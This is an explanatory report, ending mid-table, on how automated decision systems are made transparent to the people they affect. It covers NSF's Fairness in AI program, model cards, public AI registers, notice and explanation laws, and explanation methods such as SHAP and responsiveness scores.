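# Making automated decision systems transparent to the people they affect

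## What does an affected person need to know, and how did this become a research problem?

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people, or that produces scores, rankings or flags that influence those decisions. Lenders, employers, landlords, benefits agencies and courts use such systems. The organisation that uses a system is its deployer, and the company that built it, often a different one, is its developer. The affected person, whom the decision is about, seldom uses the software and may not know that it exists. Researchers who work on transparency to affected people study what those people could learn about the system, and how. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, made transparency one topic of a joint program with Amazon in funding calls issued from 2019 to 2021. The problem is still open as of December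 2026.

Suppose that a woman applies to rent an apartment and the landlord turns her down. The landlord had bought a score on her from a screening company, and the refusal is a two-line email that does not mention it. She might ask five questions:

1. Did anyone use an automated system on me?
2. What data about me did it use?
3. How does it work in general?
4. Why did it give this result in my case?
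5. What can I do about it?

She has no reason to ask the other questions until the first is answered. Knowing what data the system used lets her spot some errors without any mathematics, such as an eviction that belongs to someone else with her name. The landlord or the screening company could publish one general description of how the system works for all applicants, but an explanation of her score has to draw on her own file. She may then want to contest a wrong result, or she may want recourse, which is the ability to get a better decision by changing something within her power, such as paying off a debt. A transparency method helps her to the extent that it answers some of these questions in terms she can use.

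People want explanations for different reasons. In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a study of how people see decisions made by AI, participants wanted explanations that would help them detect errors and help expose discrimination in the screening of job applications. Some saw an explanation as a mark of respect, and some just liked to have reasons. Participants also gave reasons why an explanation might be unnecessary. A courteous paragraph might satisfy the wish for respect, but it would do little to help someone find a mistake in her record.

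### Transparency, explainability and accountability

Funders and researchers tend to list these three words together, but the words have different meanings. Transparency, the broadest, means that people can get accurate information about a system, including that a deployer uses it. Experts who advised the US Justice Department on AI in sentencing asked for something close to this, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Can courts safeguard fairness in an AI age*. They said that everyone who uses AI or is affected by its recommendation should understand what data it used and how it reached its result. They also wanted the judge's procedure for using the system's guidance to be clear, a requirement that concerns the court rather than the software.

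Explainability is narrower than transparency and means that someone can give understandable reasons for what a model produces. *Making Transparency Advocates* traces the field of explainable AI to earlier study of algorithmic transparency. Accountability means that a person or organisation has to answer for the decision and put it right if it is wrong.

The applicant could have any of these without the others. The screening company might publish its whole scoring method and still give her no reason for her own score. The landlord might send her a list of reasons without telling her that software supplied them. Or she might learn everything about the decision and find that nobody is required to reconsider it.

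### Three sources of opacity

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why an outsider cannot see how an algorithm reaches its results. One is deliberate secrecy, which a company may use to protect a trade secret or an agency may use to keep people from gaming the system. Another is lack of technical knowledge, since most people cannot read code. The last is the complexity of learned models. A machine learning system sets its own internal weights from large amounts of data, and those weights need not match any step in human reasoning. In one of Burrell's examples, a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits, the inner units did not pick out the strokes and loops that a person would look for.

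Each source calls for a different remedy. A legal duty to disclose can end secrecy, but it doesn't help a tenant who receives ten thousand lines of code. She needs a plain explanation or an expert on her side. Neither disclosure nor education is enough when the source is the complexity of a learned model, because even the engineers who built the model may not be able to say why it scored one applicant below another. Only this last source is mainly a problem for computer science, which is relevant to how NSF took up the subject.

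### The Fairness in AI program

According to NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI*, NSF and Amazon began discussing a joint grant program more than a year before the first awards. Their discussions led to the NSF Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon, or FAI program. Henry Kautz, the director of the NSF division that ran it, said in Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021) that each partner planned to give about $10 million over three years.

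NSF (2019) argued in the first solicitation (a public call for research proposals), NSF 19-571, that broad acceptance of AI depends on its trustworthiness, which in turn depends on the ability to "ensure, assess, and ultimately demonstrate" fairness, transparency, explainability and accountability. NSF listed "transparency, explainability, and accountability in AI systems" among its research topics but defined none of the three. It came closest to giving a reason for including them when it remarked that explaining how a model draws its inferences can help people understand what affects fairness, and can affect trust.

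NSF issued a second call, NSF 20-566, with a deadline of July 13, 2020. *NSF Announces Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Collaboration with Amazon*, a short summary in COSSA's newsletter for social scientists, again listed transparency and accountability among the topics. Wright (2020), in *Amazon–National Science Foundation Collaboration on Fairness in AI*, quoted a topic list, probably from this second call, that adds algorithmic advances, fairness objectives, and "broad accessibility and utility" to the 2019 list.

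The third and last call, NSF 21-585, kept the budget anticipated in 2019 but divided it into more, smaller awards. NSF (2021) identified the new award size as the significant change from the year before. The third call also differs from the first in a few other ways.

| | NSF 19-571 (2019) | NSF 21-585 (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated funding | $7.6 million | $7.6 million |
| Expected number of awards | 6 to 9 | 10 to 12 |
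| Size of one award | $750,000 to $1.25 million | $600,000 to $1 million |
| Longest duration | 3 years | 3 years |
| Computer science expertise of the lead researcher | expected | required |
| Example of work on interfaces | human interpretability of "opaque technologies and outcomes" | human interpretability of "technologies and outcomes" |

By 2021 NSF had also added the topic of participatory design, in which the people who will live with a system help to design it, but it still had not defined transparency. In a new passage, NSF explained that computer scientists could not choose a measure of fairness alone, and that the choice should draw on the views of policymakers, people who work in government and the justice system, business leaders, resource managers and product developers. Tenants, defendants and job applicants are not on that list, although work on participatory design could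 still include them.

### What the rules could fund

In every call for which NSF gave example projects, the examples leaned toward technical work. The 2019 list has six examples of technical contributions and the 2021 list has seven. They include proofs that some fairness criteria contradict each other, statistical methods for detecting bias in a running system, and the interface designs in the table. Neither list includes a register (a public list of the systems an organisation uses) or a notice (a statement to affected people that a system will be or was used on them).

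The reason is probably the kind of work NSF set out to fund. Both calls were for "fundamental computer science research", and projects had to "show computational innovation". A register needs a legal duty and someone to keep it up to date, while a notice needs good drafting and trials with readers. Either could help the refused tenant a great deal, but neither requires a new algorithm. Computer science also can't reveal whether anyone used a system on her if the landlord doesn't disclose it. The program was much better suited to studying how a model works and why it gave a certain result.

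In NSF's defence, its mission is basic research, and writing disclosure rules is the job of legislators and regulators. Its example lists were also open-ended. NSF welcomed social scientists on the teams, and it returned without review any proposal that lacked a plan for testing in real systems and a plan for evaluation. A team could therefore study real affected people, but only as part of a computational project.

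NSF's stated goal in the calls was AI systems that are "readily accepted and deployed". Acceptance is a reasonable aim for a funder, but the participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* wanted explanations for other reasons. An explanation that helps a tenant find an error will sometimes make her less willing to accept the result. A project that measured its success by trust alone could count that explanation as a failure.

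### What NSF funded

The program made 34 awards: ten in 2020, eleven in 2021 and thirteen in 2022. In *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI*, NSF described the first ten by theme, mentioning ways to build human perspectives into algorithms, techniques for finding the causes of unfair outcomes, game theory, racial disparities in health care, and the fair distribution of food and services. None of these themes is about informing the people a system affects.

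None of the eleven 2021 awards listed by NSF (2021) has "transparency" in its title. Two of the projects come close to the subject. One develops interactive explanations for education, health care and hiring, and the other organises crowds to audit systems for bias. NSF wrote that the explanations would help "users" understand decision-support systems, but in hiring the user is normally the recruiter rather than the applicant. A third project, on making legal documents intelligible to lay people, addresses the public's lack of specialist knowledge of law rather than of AI.

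NSF (2022) announced thirteen awards worth up to $9.5 million in total. One, a project at Bowling Green State University in Ohio, has "transparency" in its title and applies explainable AI to risk scores in juvenile justice. Another, at Duke University, concerns interpretable models for the care of critically ill patients. According to Amazon Science's announcement of the 2022 awards, the aim is for doctors to understand how the model combined the data, which may benefit patients, although the explanation goes to the doctor.

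### Risk scores in juvenile justice

The Bowling Green project addresses affected people directly. Juvenile justice systems in the United States score young people on how likely they are to offend again. Officials use the score to help decide, for example, whether to refer a youth to a community program or place them in a correctional center. More than 28 states use such scoring systems, according to BGSU's *Increasing Equity and Transparency in the Juvenile Justice System Through Artificial Intelligence*. The researchers, Trent Buskirk and Kelly Murphy, planned to start in Virginia with the nonprofit Child Trends.

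Amazon Science gives the award as $392,993, well under the $600,000 minimum in the call. This figure probably covers only NSF's share, since the budgets NSF lists for these projects exclude Amazon's additional funding, according to NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*.

According to the project description, unexplained scores can hinder "buy-in" to the intervention that the assessment recommends. They can also hide bias, for instance if a single questionnaire item drives the scores of one race or gender.

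The abstract of a later grant, NSF award 2524726, gives a fuller plan, as reproduced on the grant-search site FindGrants. The text nearly repeats the 2022 description, so the award looks like a continuation. The researchers would first study how courts use the scores, through case data and interviews. They would then train interpretable models to predict both a youth's score and the disposition (the juvenile court's equivalent of a sentence). They would use those models to generate explanations automatically, and measure how well youths, families, judges and probation officers understand them. The explanation method that suits youths might differ from the one that suits their families. Last, they would look for errors in the scores and in their use.

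One serious limit of the plan is that it would explain a substitute that predicts the score, because most of the assessments are proprietary and the researchers do not intend to reverse engineer them. A substitute can predict the score correctly for different reasons than the original, so a youth who relied on the explanation might challenge the wrong item. In Burrell's terms, the vendor's secrecy is a large part of the obstacle here, and the project tries to work around it by modeling the score. A state could address that secrecy more directly by refusing to buy a tool without the right to disclose its formula, but it would still need the part of the plan that tests what families understand.

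The later grant's text replaces the 2022 phrase "potential bias" in the scores with "potential error". It also drops the references to race but keeps a comparison of boys and girls. FindGrants lists the later award at up to $272,000, with a date of March 31, 2027, which is probably when it ends. BGSU's page on the project, last updated in May 2026, gives no results.

Child Trends' *Beyond the Black Box*, a related study with separate NSF funding, examined the judge's part. Researchers combined court data from a large southern state with surveys of judges to learn how often judges choose dispositions that match a youth's risk level. Buskirk, by then at Old Dominion University, was a consultant. The team also built a web application that lets a user change a young person's race, offense, risk level or community and see how the court's likely decision changes. Information about the decision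 is closer to what a family would ask for, since even a perfect explanation of the risk score is of little use if the judge gave the score no weight.

### The dispute over Amazon's money

The program drew criticism before NSF had made any awards. In 2019, Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, objected in *Nature* to the technology industry's efforts to shape the debate on AI ethics, as AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* reported. He argued that organisations working on fair AI "must be publicly funded, subject to peer review and transparent to civil society". He also wanted governments to make companies share data, under protection, with publicly funded researchers insulated from the companies.

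NSF replied that Amazon would play no part in selecting proposals and that the research would be open, with public datasets and open-source tools. Amazon's researchers could advise a project only if the awardee asked or consented. The solicitations support NSF's account, since NSF ran the peer review and Amazon could not observe it or receive proposals, only summary figures such as the number of submissions. By 2021 NSF had added that people who worked for Amazon could join a proposal only if their primary post was elsewhere, and only in that capacity.

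These safeguards protect the choice among proposals but not the earlier choice of what research to ask for, where Benkler's worry about agenda-setting also applies. In *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI*, NSF wrote that framing research questions around real-world data and systems would let technology companies apply the results quickly. A duty on companies to tell people about their systems is not a result that companies can apply in this way.

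NSF's habit of funding transparency research as computer science seems to have contributed at least as much as Amazon did to the narrow reading of transparency. In a separate letter to computer scientists, *Fairness, Ethics, Accountability, and Transparency*, NSF invited work on transparency through its ordinary programs, without Amazon's money. That letter also didn't define transparency, and it encouraged researchers to choose their own definitions.

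In 2021, Kautz described the program as lasting three years, and the 2022 awards came from its last call for proposals. NSF now lists it as archived.

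## Do published documents, registers and notices tell people what is used on them?

Developers already publish standard documents on their models and data, and some governments publish registers of the automated systems they use. From January 1, 2027, laws in Colorado and California will also require notices to the people affected in some cases. How much any of this helps someone like the refused tenant depends largely on which readers it was written for.

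### Model cards and datasheets

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a trained model. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the nine-section format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018).

| Section | What the developer fills in |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, training method, license, and a contact for questions |
| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope |
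| Factors | Groups of people, environmental conditions or technical attributes that may affect performance |
| Metrics | Performance measures and decision thresholds |
| Evaluation data | The datasets on which the developer tested the model |
| Training data | The datasets from which the model learned, or at least their spread across the relevant factors |
| Quantitative analyses | Test results, broken down by factor |
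| Ethical considerations | Data, effects on human life, risks and harms, and steps to reduce them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Anything else that a user of the model should know |

A datasheet does the same job for a dataset. Gebru and colleagues proposed it in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) and grouped its questions by stages in a dataset's life: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) gives examples of what each group covers. Under collection, the dataset's creators explain how they acquired the data, who did the work and whether the people involved knew about it. Under uses, they list the tasks the data has already been used for and consider whether its makeup could affect later ones. Under maintenance, they name someone to contact.

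Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset creators to read the datasheet questions before collecting any data, so that they would notice problems early. According to *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023), the other intended readers are the dataset's "consumers", meaning the people who will build something with it. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) notes a concern that model cards, too, may suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's outputs.

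A complete card from the screening company would help the tenant with her third question, how the system works in general. A datasheet would give her some idea of the kinds of data involved, but it describes the records a model learned from. The stranger's eviction would be in her own file, which neither document covers. She also couldn't learn from either document that the landlord had bought a score, why hers was low or what to do about it. She would need to know the model's name before she could look for its card.

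Many developers also leave much of the card empty. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) studied 97,940 models that each had more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models. They ran a tool that turns a model's page into a standard inventory and scores the inventory's completeness. The average score for model-card information was 19.5%. The tool found a named dataset for 39% of the models, technical limitations for 17% and a safety risk assessment for 10%. About half of the models with both a linked research paper and a named dataset had stated limitations, compared with 7% of the models with neither.

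Some of the lowest figures probably result from the tool's limitations rather than gaps in the cards. The tool found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which is hard to believe of a standard section, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction method may influence the results. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a study of only 100 Hugging Face cards, reports better coverage of the technical sections. More than 90% of those cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but more than 80% had nothing on interpretability, so developers seem to document what other developers need.

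Neither sample is very informative about tenant screening. More than four-fifths of the models in the larger study generate text, and a company that sells a proprietary score has little reason to put its model on a sharing platform.

### How registers work

A register lists systems by the organisation that uses them rather than by model. Officials identify the systems their agency uses, fill in the same fields for each one and publish the entries, ideally updating them as systems change or go out of use. Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to do this. A resident can look up an agency without knowing the name of any product. But the registers that researchers have studied cover governments, so they would not list the landlord's screening company.

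Most governments have no duty to disclose the algorithmic systems they use. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries on data up to September 30, 2025. It found that 58% had some framework on the transparency and explainability of AI, but 18% required governments to disclose their own algorithmic systems, the lowest figure for any policy it measured. Colombia is among those that require disclosure. Its 2025 directive tells state bodies to publish at least a system's purpose, the data it uses and its developer.

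*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compares existing registers using 8,368 records from national and transnational sources covering 72 countries. Each register has its own headings, so Das and Guha mapped them onto 23 common fields. This let them separate information that a register never requests from information that officials were supposed to enter but didn't. They report 17 registers, although the 120 pairs they compared imply 16.

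| Field | Registers that include it |
|---|---|
| System name, responsible organisation | All |
| Type of technology | 15 |
| Description | 14 |
| Stage (planned, in use, retired and so on) | 14 |
| Risks | 2 (Netherlands, US) |
| Legal basis | 2 (France, Netherlands) |
| External evaluation | 2 (France, US) |
| How to appeal | 1 (US) |

The US federal inventory has 21 of the 23 fields, more than any other register, but it also has the lowest completion rate. On average, agencies filled in a given field for 54.9% of records, and Das and Guha name the appeals field as one of those with a low rate. Argentina's register has only five fields, all complete. Some of the blank fields in the US inventory may be harmless, since a system that makes no decisions about people needs no route of appeal, and NASA contributed more records than any other agency. But people who look up a system that did affect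 them may find the appeals field blank.

A system's absence from a register is also weak evidence that the government doesn't use it. Das and Guha compared the 1,507 records in the Dutch national register with the 168 Dutch records in a transnational database and could match only nine. For the United Kingdom, they matched six from two lists of about 130 each. Differences in names and languages will have hidden some matches, so the true overlap is probably larger, but the lists are clearly incomplete.

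Canada published its first federal register in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, read all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the government's more than 200 institutions. They report that 86.3% of the systems are for government employees to use, but these systems can still affect people outside government. The border agency's Fuzzy Search, for instance, flags travelers as high-risk and draws on 28 banks of personal data, yet its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags. Almost a quarter of the entries do not specify the system's data.

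Which tools a register lists also depends on what officials count as AI. Chinook, a tool that summarises visa applications for immigration officers, does not appear in Canada's register under that name. The immigration department says it is a spreadsheet tool, not AI. The distinction hardly matters to an applicant, because an officer who reads a summary instead of the file may miss something either way.

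### One entry against the five questions

A Dutch city's register includes an entry on Avola, software that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studies the entry and gives the city a fictitious name. Avola is a business rule engine, so it applies rules that people wrote, in this case those of welfare law, instead of learning from data. A caseworker makes the final decision.

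| Her question | Does the entry answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did anyone use an automated system on me? | Partly. The city uses Avola for decisions of this kind, but she has to infer that it did so in her case. |
| What data about me did it use? | Partly. The entry lists the datasets but cannot show what they contain about her. |
| How does it work in general? | Partly. The entry identifies the legal articles and the caseworker's role, with little on how the software applies the law. |
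| Why did it give this result in my case? | No. |
| What can I do about it? | Partly. It describes the complaints procedure and freedom of information requests. |

This entry is fairly good, and it answers the last question more fully than the fields of most national registers would allow. But it still doesn't give the applicant a clear way to get a remedy. Staff of civil society organisations who examined it could not tell how the city would handle a complaint. They thought a freedom of information request would be too difficult for most citizens, and they named other routes that the entry omits, including the data protection authority, the civil courts and the ombudsman (a public official who investigates complaints against the city).

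An ombudsman's employee said Avola might check an applicant against out-of-date records. The caseworker might then trust the result, believing that the software merely applies the law, and refuse an eligible applicant. The register entry would not help the applicant discover the mistake. She would need to see her own data and the rule she had supposedly failed. In principle the city could show her both, since Avola lacks the complexity of a learned model.

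The entry also records that the city assessed the system's effects on data protection and fundamental rights, but it omits the findings. de Troya and colleagues obtained the fundamental rights assessment from the city. It contained no evidence of rights violations, but when asked which error measures the city had used, it answered only that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. A reader of the register would see only that the assessment had taken place, and might be more reassured by that than is justified.

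### Who can use a register

Das and colleagues conclude from the Canadian case that registers risk offering "visibility without contestability". In their view, the entries present AI as reliable tools for office efficiency and leave out the uncertainty and human judgment that someone would need to know about to challenge a decision. People may then trust the government more without being any better able to hold it to account.

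One reply is that ordinary citizens were never the only audience for registers, or even the best one. The Dutch government says its national register is for citizens, their advocates, the media and supervisors. Some critics in government and academia would design registers mainly for watchdogs and oversight bodies, which can read technical material and act for the people affected. Rotterdam's court of auditors found it unclear whom the city's register was supposed to inform. There is also some evidence that registers help inside government, because filling them in makes officials review their systems and the risks.

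The study of Avola is a small test of this reply, with eight participants: four from the city, two from the ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations. The outside experts got more from the entry than an applicant would. They spotted missing complaint routes, asked whether the risk assessments were up to date and wanted to know what happened to error reports. But de Troya and colleagues found that the entry left these experts with more questions than answers. One of the ombudsman's staff spoke of "the illusion of explanatory power", and said the office cared more about how a citizen was affected than about how the system worked.

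The reply therefore seems right about who can use a register, but it seems to overstate what current entries give them. Publishing the assessments themselves, not just a note that they exist, would be an easy improvement. Even then, an advocate can only help with an individual case if the affected person comes forward, which may not happen if that person doesn't know software played a part.

### Canada's visa triage system

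The Canadian government published much more than a register entry about one system, which its immigration department uses to sort visitor visa applications from abroad by complexity. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared this material with what visa applicants wrote online. The system can automatically find an applicant eligible, and an officer then checks whether the person is admissible to Canada. Only officers can refuse an applicant, and the department does not show them the system's rules or analysis.

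The department published a peer review by the National Research Council and an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the questionnaire that Canadian federal bodies complete to rate the risk of an automated system. The reviewers praised the transparency of the model, a decision tree whose branching tests a person can follow. They suggested trying more complex designs, but the department kept this one because it wanted a model it could explain. However, the assessment gives little detail on which facts about an applicant the model uses or how it defines complexity. Only nine of the assessment's 65 questions about risk ask for a written explanation.

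To study the applicants' side, the researchers collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. About 5% fell into groups specifically about visitor visas, and these contain a lot of guesswork. One person wrote that an officer had refused a friend a transit visa for insufficient funds, though the friend had declared C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours. "Is this not enough?" the person asked. Others wondered whether a US visa would speed things up, or compared waiting times to predict their own. The assessment rated the system's effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", but the timing of a decision could matter to applicants. One woman was trying to get her parents a visa before her baby was due.

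The study can't show how much of this confusion the algorithm caused. A full account of the triage model would not have explained why an officer thought C$1,500 was too little, since the model doesn't refuse applications. Triage may have affected how long people waited, but the people posting rarely mentioned algorithms. People who post about a visa are also probably more likely than most applicants to have had trouble with one. Das and colleagues do show that a department can document a simple model and satisfy expert reviewers while applicants who want to know about their own applications still rely on strangers' anecdotes.

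### Duties to give notice

A notice can inform people whom a register fails to reach, because the deployer has to bring it to their attention. California's privacy regulator has adopted rules requiring such notices, and businesses that already use automated systems must comply by January 1, 2027. The rules apply to decisions about financial services, housing, education, employment and health care. Before using a system for such a decision, a business must explain the system's purpose, the categories of personal information that affect the output, and how it will use the output in the decision. It must also describe in the notice the person's right to opt out, which has exceptions. Afterwards, the person can ask how the system processed their information and how the business used the result.

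In the tenant's case, such a notice could answer the first question and much of the next two before the landlord decided anything. But the California rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They would not apply if the landlord understood the score, weighed it with other relevant information and had the authority to decide either way. The rules therefore leave out many systems that influence a decision without making it. They would also not cover many small landlords, because the state's privacy law applies only to businesses above certain revenue or data thresholds.

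Colorado's SB 26-189 takes effect on the same day and likewise provides for notice before use and disclosure after a decision. Early notice gives a rental applicant the chance to correct her record while that can still change the outcome, although she may skim past the notice among the other paperwork. She has a reason to read the later disclosure, but the apartment may have gone to someone else by the time it arrives.

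Spain most recently addressed workplace algorithms in Royal Decree 723/2026. Since 2021, Spanish employers have had to tell workers' representatives about the parameters and rules of algorithms that affect working conditions, so the law already relies on intermediaries who can question an employer on behalf of all workers.

Australia's new duty, which begins on December 10, 2026, is a weaker form of notice. Organisations covered by its Privacy Act will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use in decisions that could significantly affect people, and what kinds of decisions these are. The duty also covers programs that do something substantially and directly related to a decision, so it can still apply when a human makes the decision. But an applicant would have to read the policy herself, and it would contain nothing about her own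 application.

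## Can a person be told why the decision went against them?

Since the 1970s, lenders in the United States have had to give refused applicants their reasons, and in 2025 the EU's highest court confirmed a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. Neither body of law prescribes a method for working out the reasons. Companies often rely on software that ranks a model's inputs by importance, and the results can be accurate but useless to the person who receives them.

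### What the law requires

A US lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice listing the "principal reasons" for the decision. Official guidance requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. However, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the guidance advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes two main purposes of the duty, which are to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their grounds and to help applicants correct errors or see where they fell short.

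The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 stating that the duty applies in full to decisions made with complex algorithms. It withdrew them in May 2025 along with other guidance. The duty comes from a statute and remains in force, so a lender that uses a complex model must still give applicants accurate reasons. The statute covers only credit, so the refused tenant could not claim such reasons from her landlord. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a landlord who refuses someone because of a screening report to tell them so and name the company that supplied it. The post-decision disclosures in Colorado and California may add to this from 2027.

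The main European ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The agency told CK only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score suggesting her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. The city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce that ruling, accepted the agency's answer anyway, so CK went back to court.

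An expert for the Vienna court thought CK should receive the formula, her own value for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check the agency's account. On February 27, 2025, the Court of Justice instead held that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" so the person can understand which of their data it used and contest the result. A bare formula or a description of every step would not satisfy this, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

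The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must now show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Someone like CK may therefore have to rely on an official's check instead of making her own. CK waited more than five years between the Austrian ruling and this one.

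The GDPR right can apply even when a human formally decides. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, cites a 2023 ruling that extended the GDPR's rules to scores from an outside company if the decision-maker "draws strongly" on them. Since November 20, 2026, a newer EU directive on consumer credit has required a clear explanation whenever a credit assessment involves any automated processing.

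Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, an affected person can also ask the deployer of a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and Górski argues that it therefore does not cover credit scoring. It would be more useful in areas such as hiring. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to the listed uses that Article 86 covers, so the right will probably have little practical effect before then.

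### How software produces reasons

Lenders usually find their principal reasons by feature attribution, which scores how much each feature (an item of data such as income) contributed to one output of a model. SHAP, a widely used method, works roughly like this:

1. Choose a reference for comparison, such as an approved applicant.
2. Starting from the reference, switch one feature at a time to the refused applicant's value, and record how much the model's risk score changes.
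3. Repeat this for every possible order of switching, since the effect of one feature can depend on the others.
4. Average the changes for each feature. The averages add up to the whole difference between the two people's scores.

The lender then lists the features with the highest averages. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. In half of the orders, credit history switches before credit use and adds nothing. In the other half it switches after credit use and adds 4, so its average is 2, and the same is true of credit use. A letter with two reasons would therefore list delinquency and inquiries, and the applicant would have no reason to check the credit-use figure, even though correcting an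 error in that figure alone would lower the score by 4.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change, which is close to what the Court suggested. The software tries altered versions of the applicant's data on the model and keeps the smallest change that leads to approval. The lender can then write, for example, that it would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. Some explanations describe a change the applicant can't make. In one of Górski's examples, a 55-year-old applicant learns that the lender would have approved someone aged 50 or younger. The applicant might still use that explanation in a complaint about age discrimination.

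### Reasons that a person can act on

Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, propose choosing the reasons by whether a change to them would help. The responsiveness score of a feature is the share of feasible changes to that feature alone that turn the refusal into an approval:

μⱼ(x) = Pr[ f(x + a) = approval | a ∈ Aⱼ(x) ]

Here x is the applicant's data, f is the model, and Aⱼ(x) is the set of feasible changes to feature j. Each change includes its unavoidable side effects. For example, an applicant who builds a longer account history also gets older.

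In their made-up example, the applicant has three loans, no guarantor and is 24 years old.

| Change | Loans | Guarantor | Age | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | No | 24 | Refuse |
| Pay off one loan | 2 | No | 24 | Approve |
| Pay off two loans | 1 | No | 24 | Refuse |
| Pay off all loans | 0 | No | 24 | Approve |
| Find a guarantor | 3 | Yes | 24 | Approve |

Two of the three feasible changes to the number of loans would reverse the refusal, so that feature scores 2/3. The only feasible change to the guarantor would also reverse it, so the guarantor scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it. A list of reasons doesn't show which changes would work. An applicant who reads "number of loans" and pays off two of them will be refused again.

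Cheon and colleagues tested the idea on three public lending datasets, using letters that gave up to four reasons. These are the results for logistic regression, the simplest of their three model types.

| | HELOC | German | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the dataset | 5,842 | 1,000 | 120,268 |
| Refused by the model | 56.1% | 22.9% | 24.6% |
| *Of those refused:* | | | |
| One change could bring approval | 41.0% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
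| Only a combination of changes could | 36.8% | 18.3% | 12.0% |
| No feasible change could | 22.2% | 7.4% | 15.6% |
| SHAP letter lists no feature that works alone | 77.3% | 100.0% | 46.8% |

Limiting SHAP to features that people can in principle change helped only somewhat. On the HELOC data, 70.3% of the letters still listed no feature that could change the decision on its own. These figures slightly understate SHAP's usefulness, because a letter counts as a failure even if changing two of its listed features together would work. The responsiveness method scores perfectly on this measure, but only because it leaves out features that don't work alone.

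It also gives no explanation to the other 59% of refused applicants in the HELOC data. Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding explanations when no change can help and notifying developers or regulators instead. That would spare applicants some false hope, but they may still need the reasons to find a mistake in their records, and US lenders must provide them. Responsiveness scores therefore seem more useful as an addition to the principal reasons than as a replacement.

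Naming a responsive feature may not be enough if the letter doesn't say which way the feature must change and by how much. In a further test with a more complex model, one applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66% but not at 55%. Another applicant, with a monthly income of $4,100, could get approval only by earning at least $581 less. Fewer than 7% of the letters based on SHAP or LIME, another attribution method, listed even one feature that could lead to approval on its own, would still do so at any value past a threshold, and had to change in the direction people would expect.

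NSF supported the work under award IIS-2313105. This is probably not an FAI award, because its number suggests a 2023 proposal, after the FAI program's last call.

### A true reason and a second refusal

The problem remains even when the rules are readable. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has net assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home suitable to live in, and either fact alone disqualifies it. A language model, given the rules and the application, wrote that the family's assets were too high. That is true, but if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the agency will still refuse it because of the home.

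Arunkumar V counts an explanation as giving recourse if changing the facts it cites could reverse the decision without changing what the person is asking for. When several reasons are each enough for a refusal, the explanation has to include at least one fact from each reason. The study tested this on 420 cases from seven sets of rules, including rules for food assistance, student aid and public housing. Twenty language models wrote 141,750 explanations. These are the results for refusals with more than one reason, under the default instruction to write two to four sentences.

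| Models | Explanations that gave recourse |
|---|---|
| Five frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI | 92% to 99% |
| Four open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters | 44% to 97% |
| Eleven open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters | 23% to 70% |

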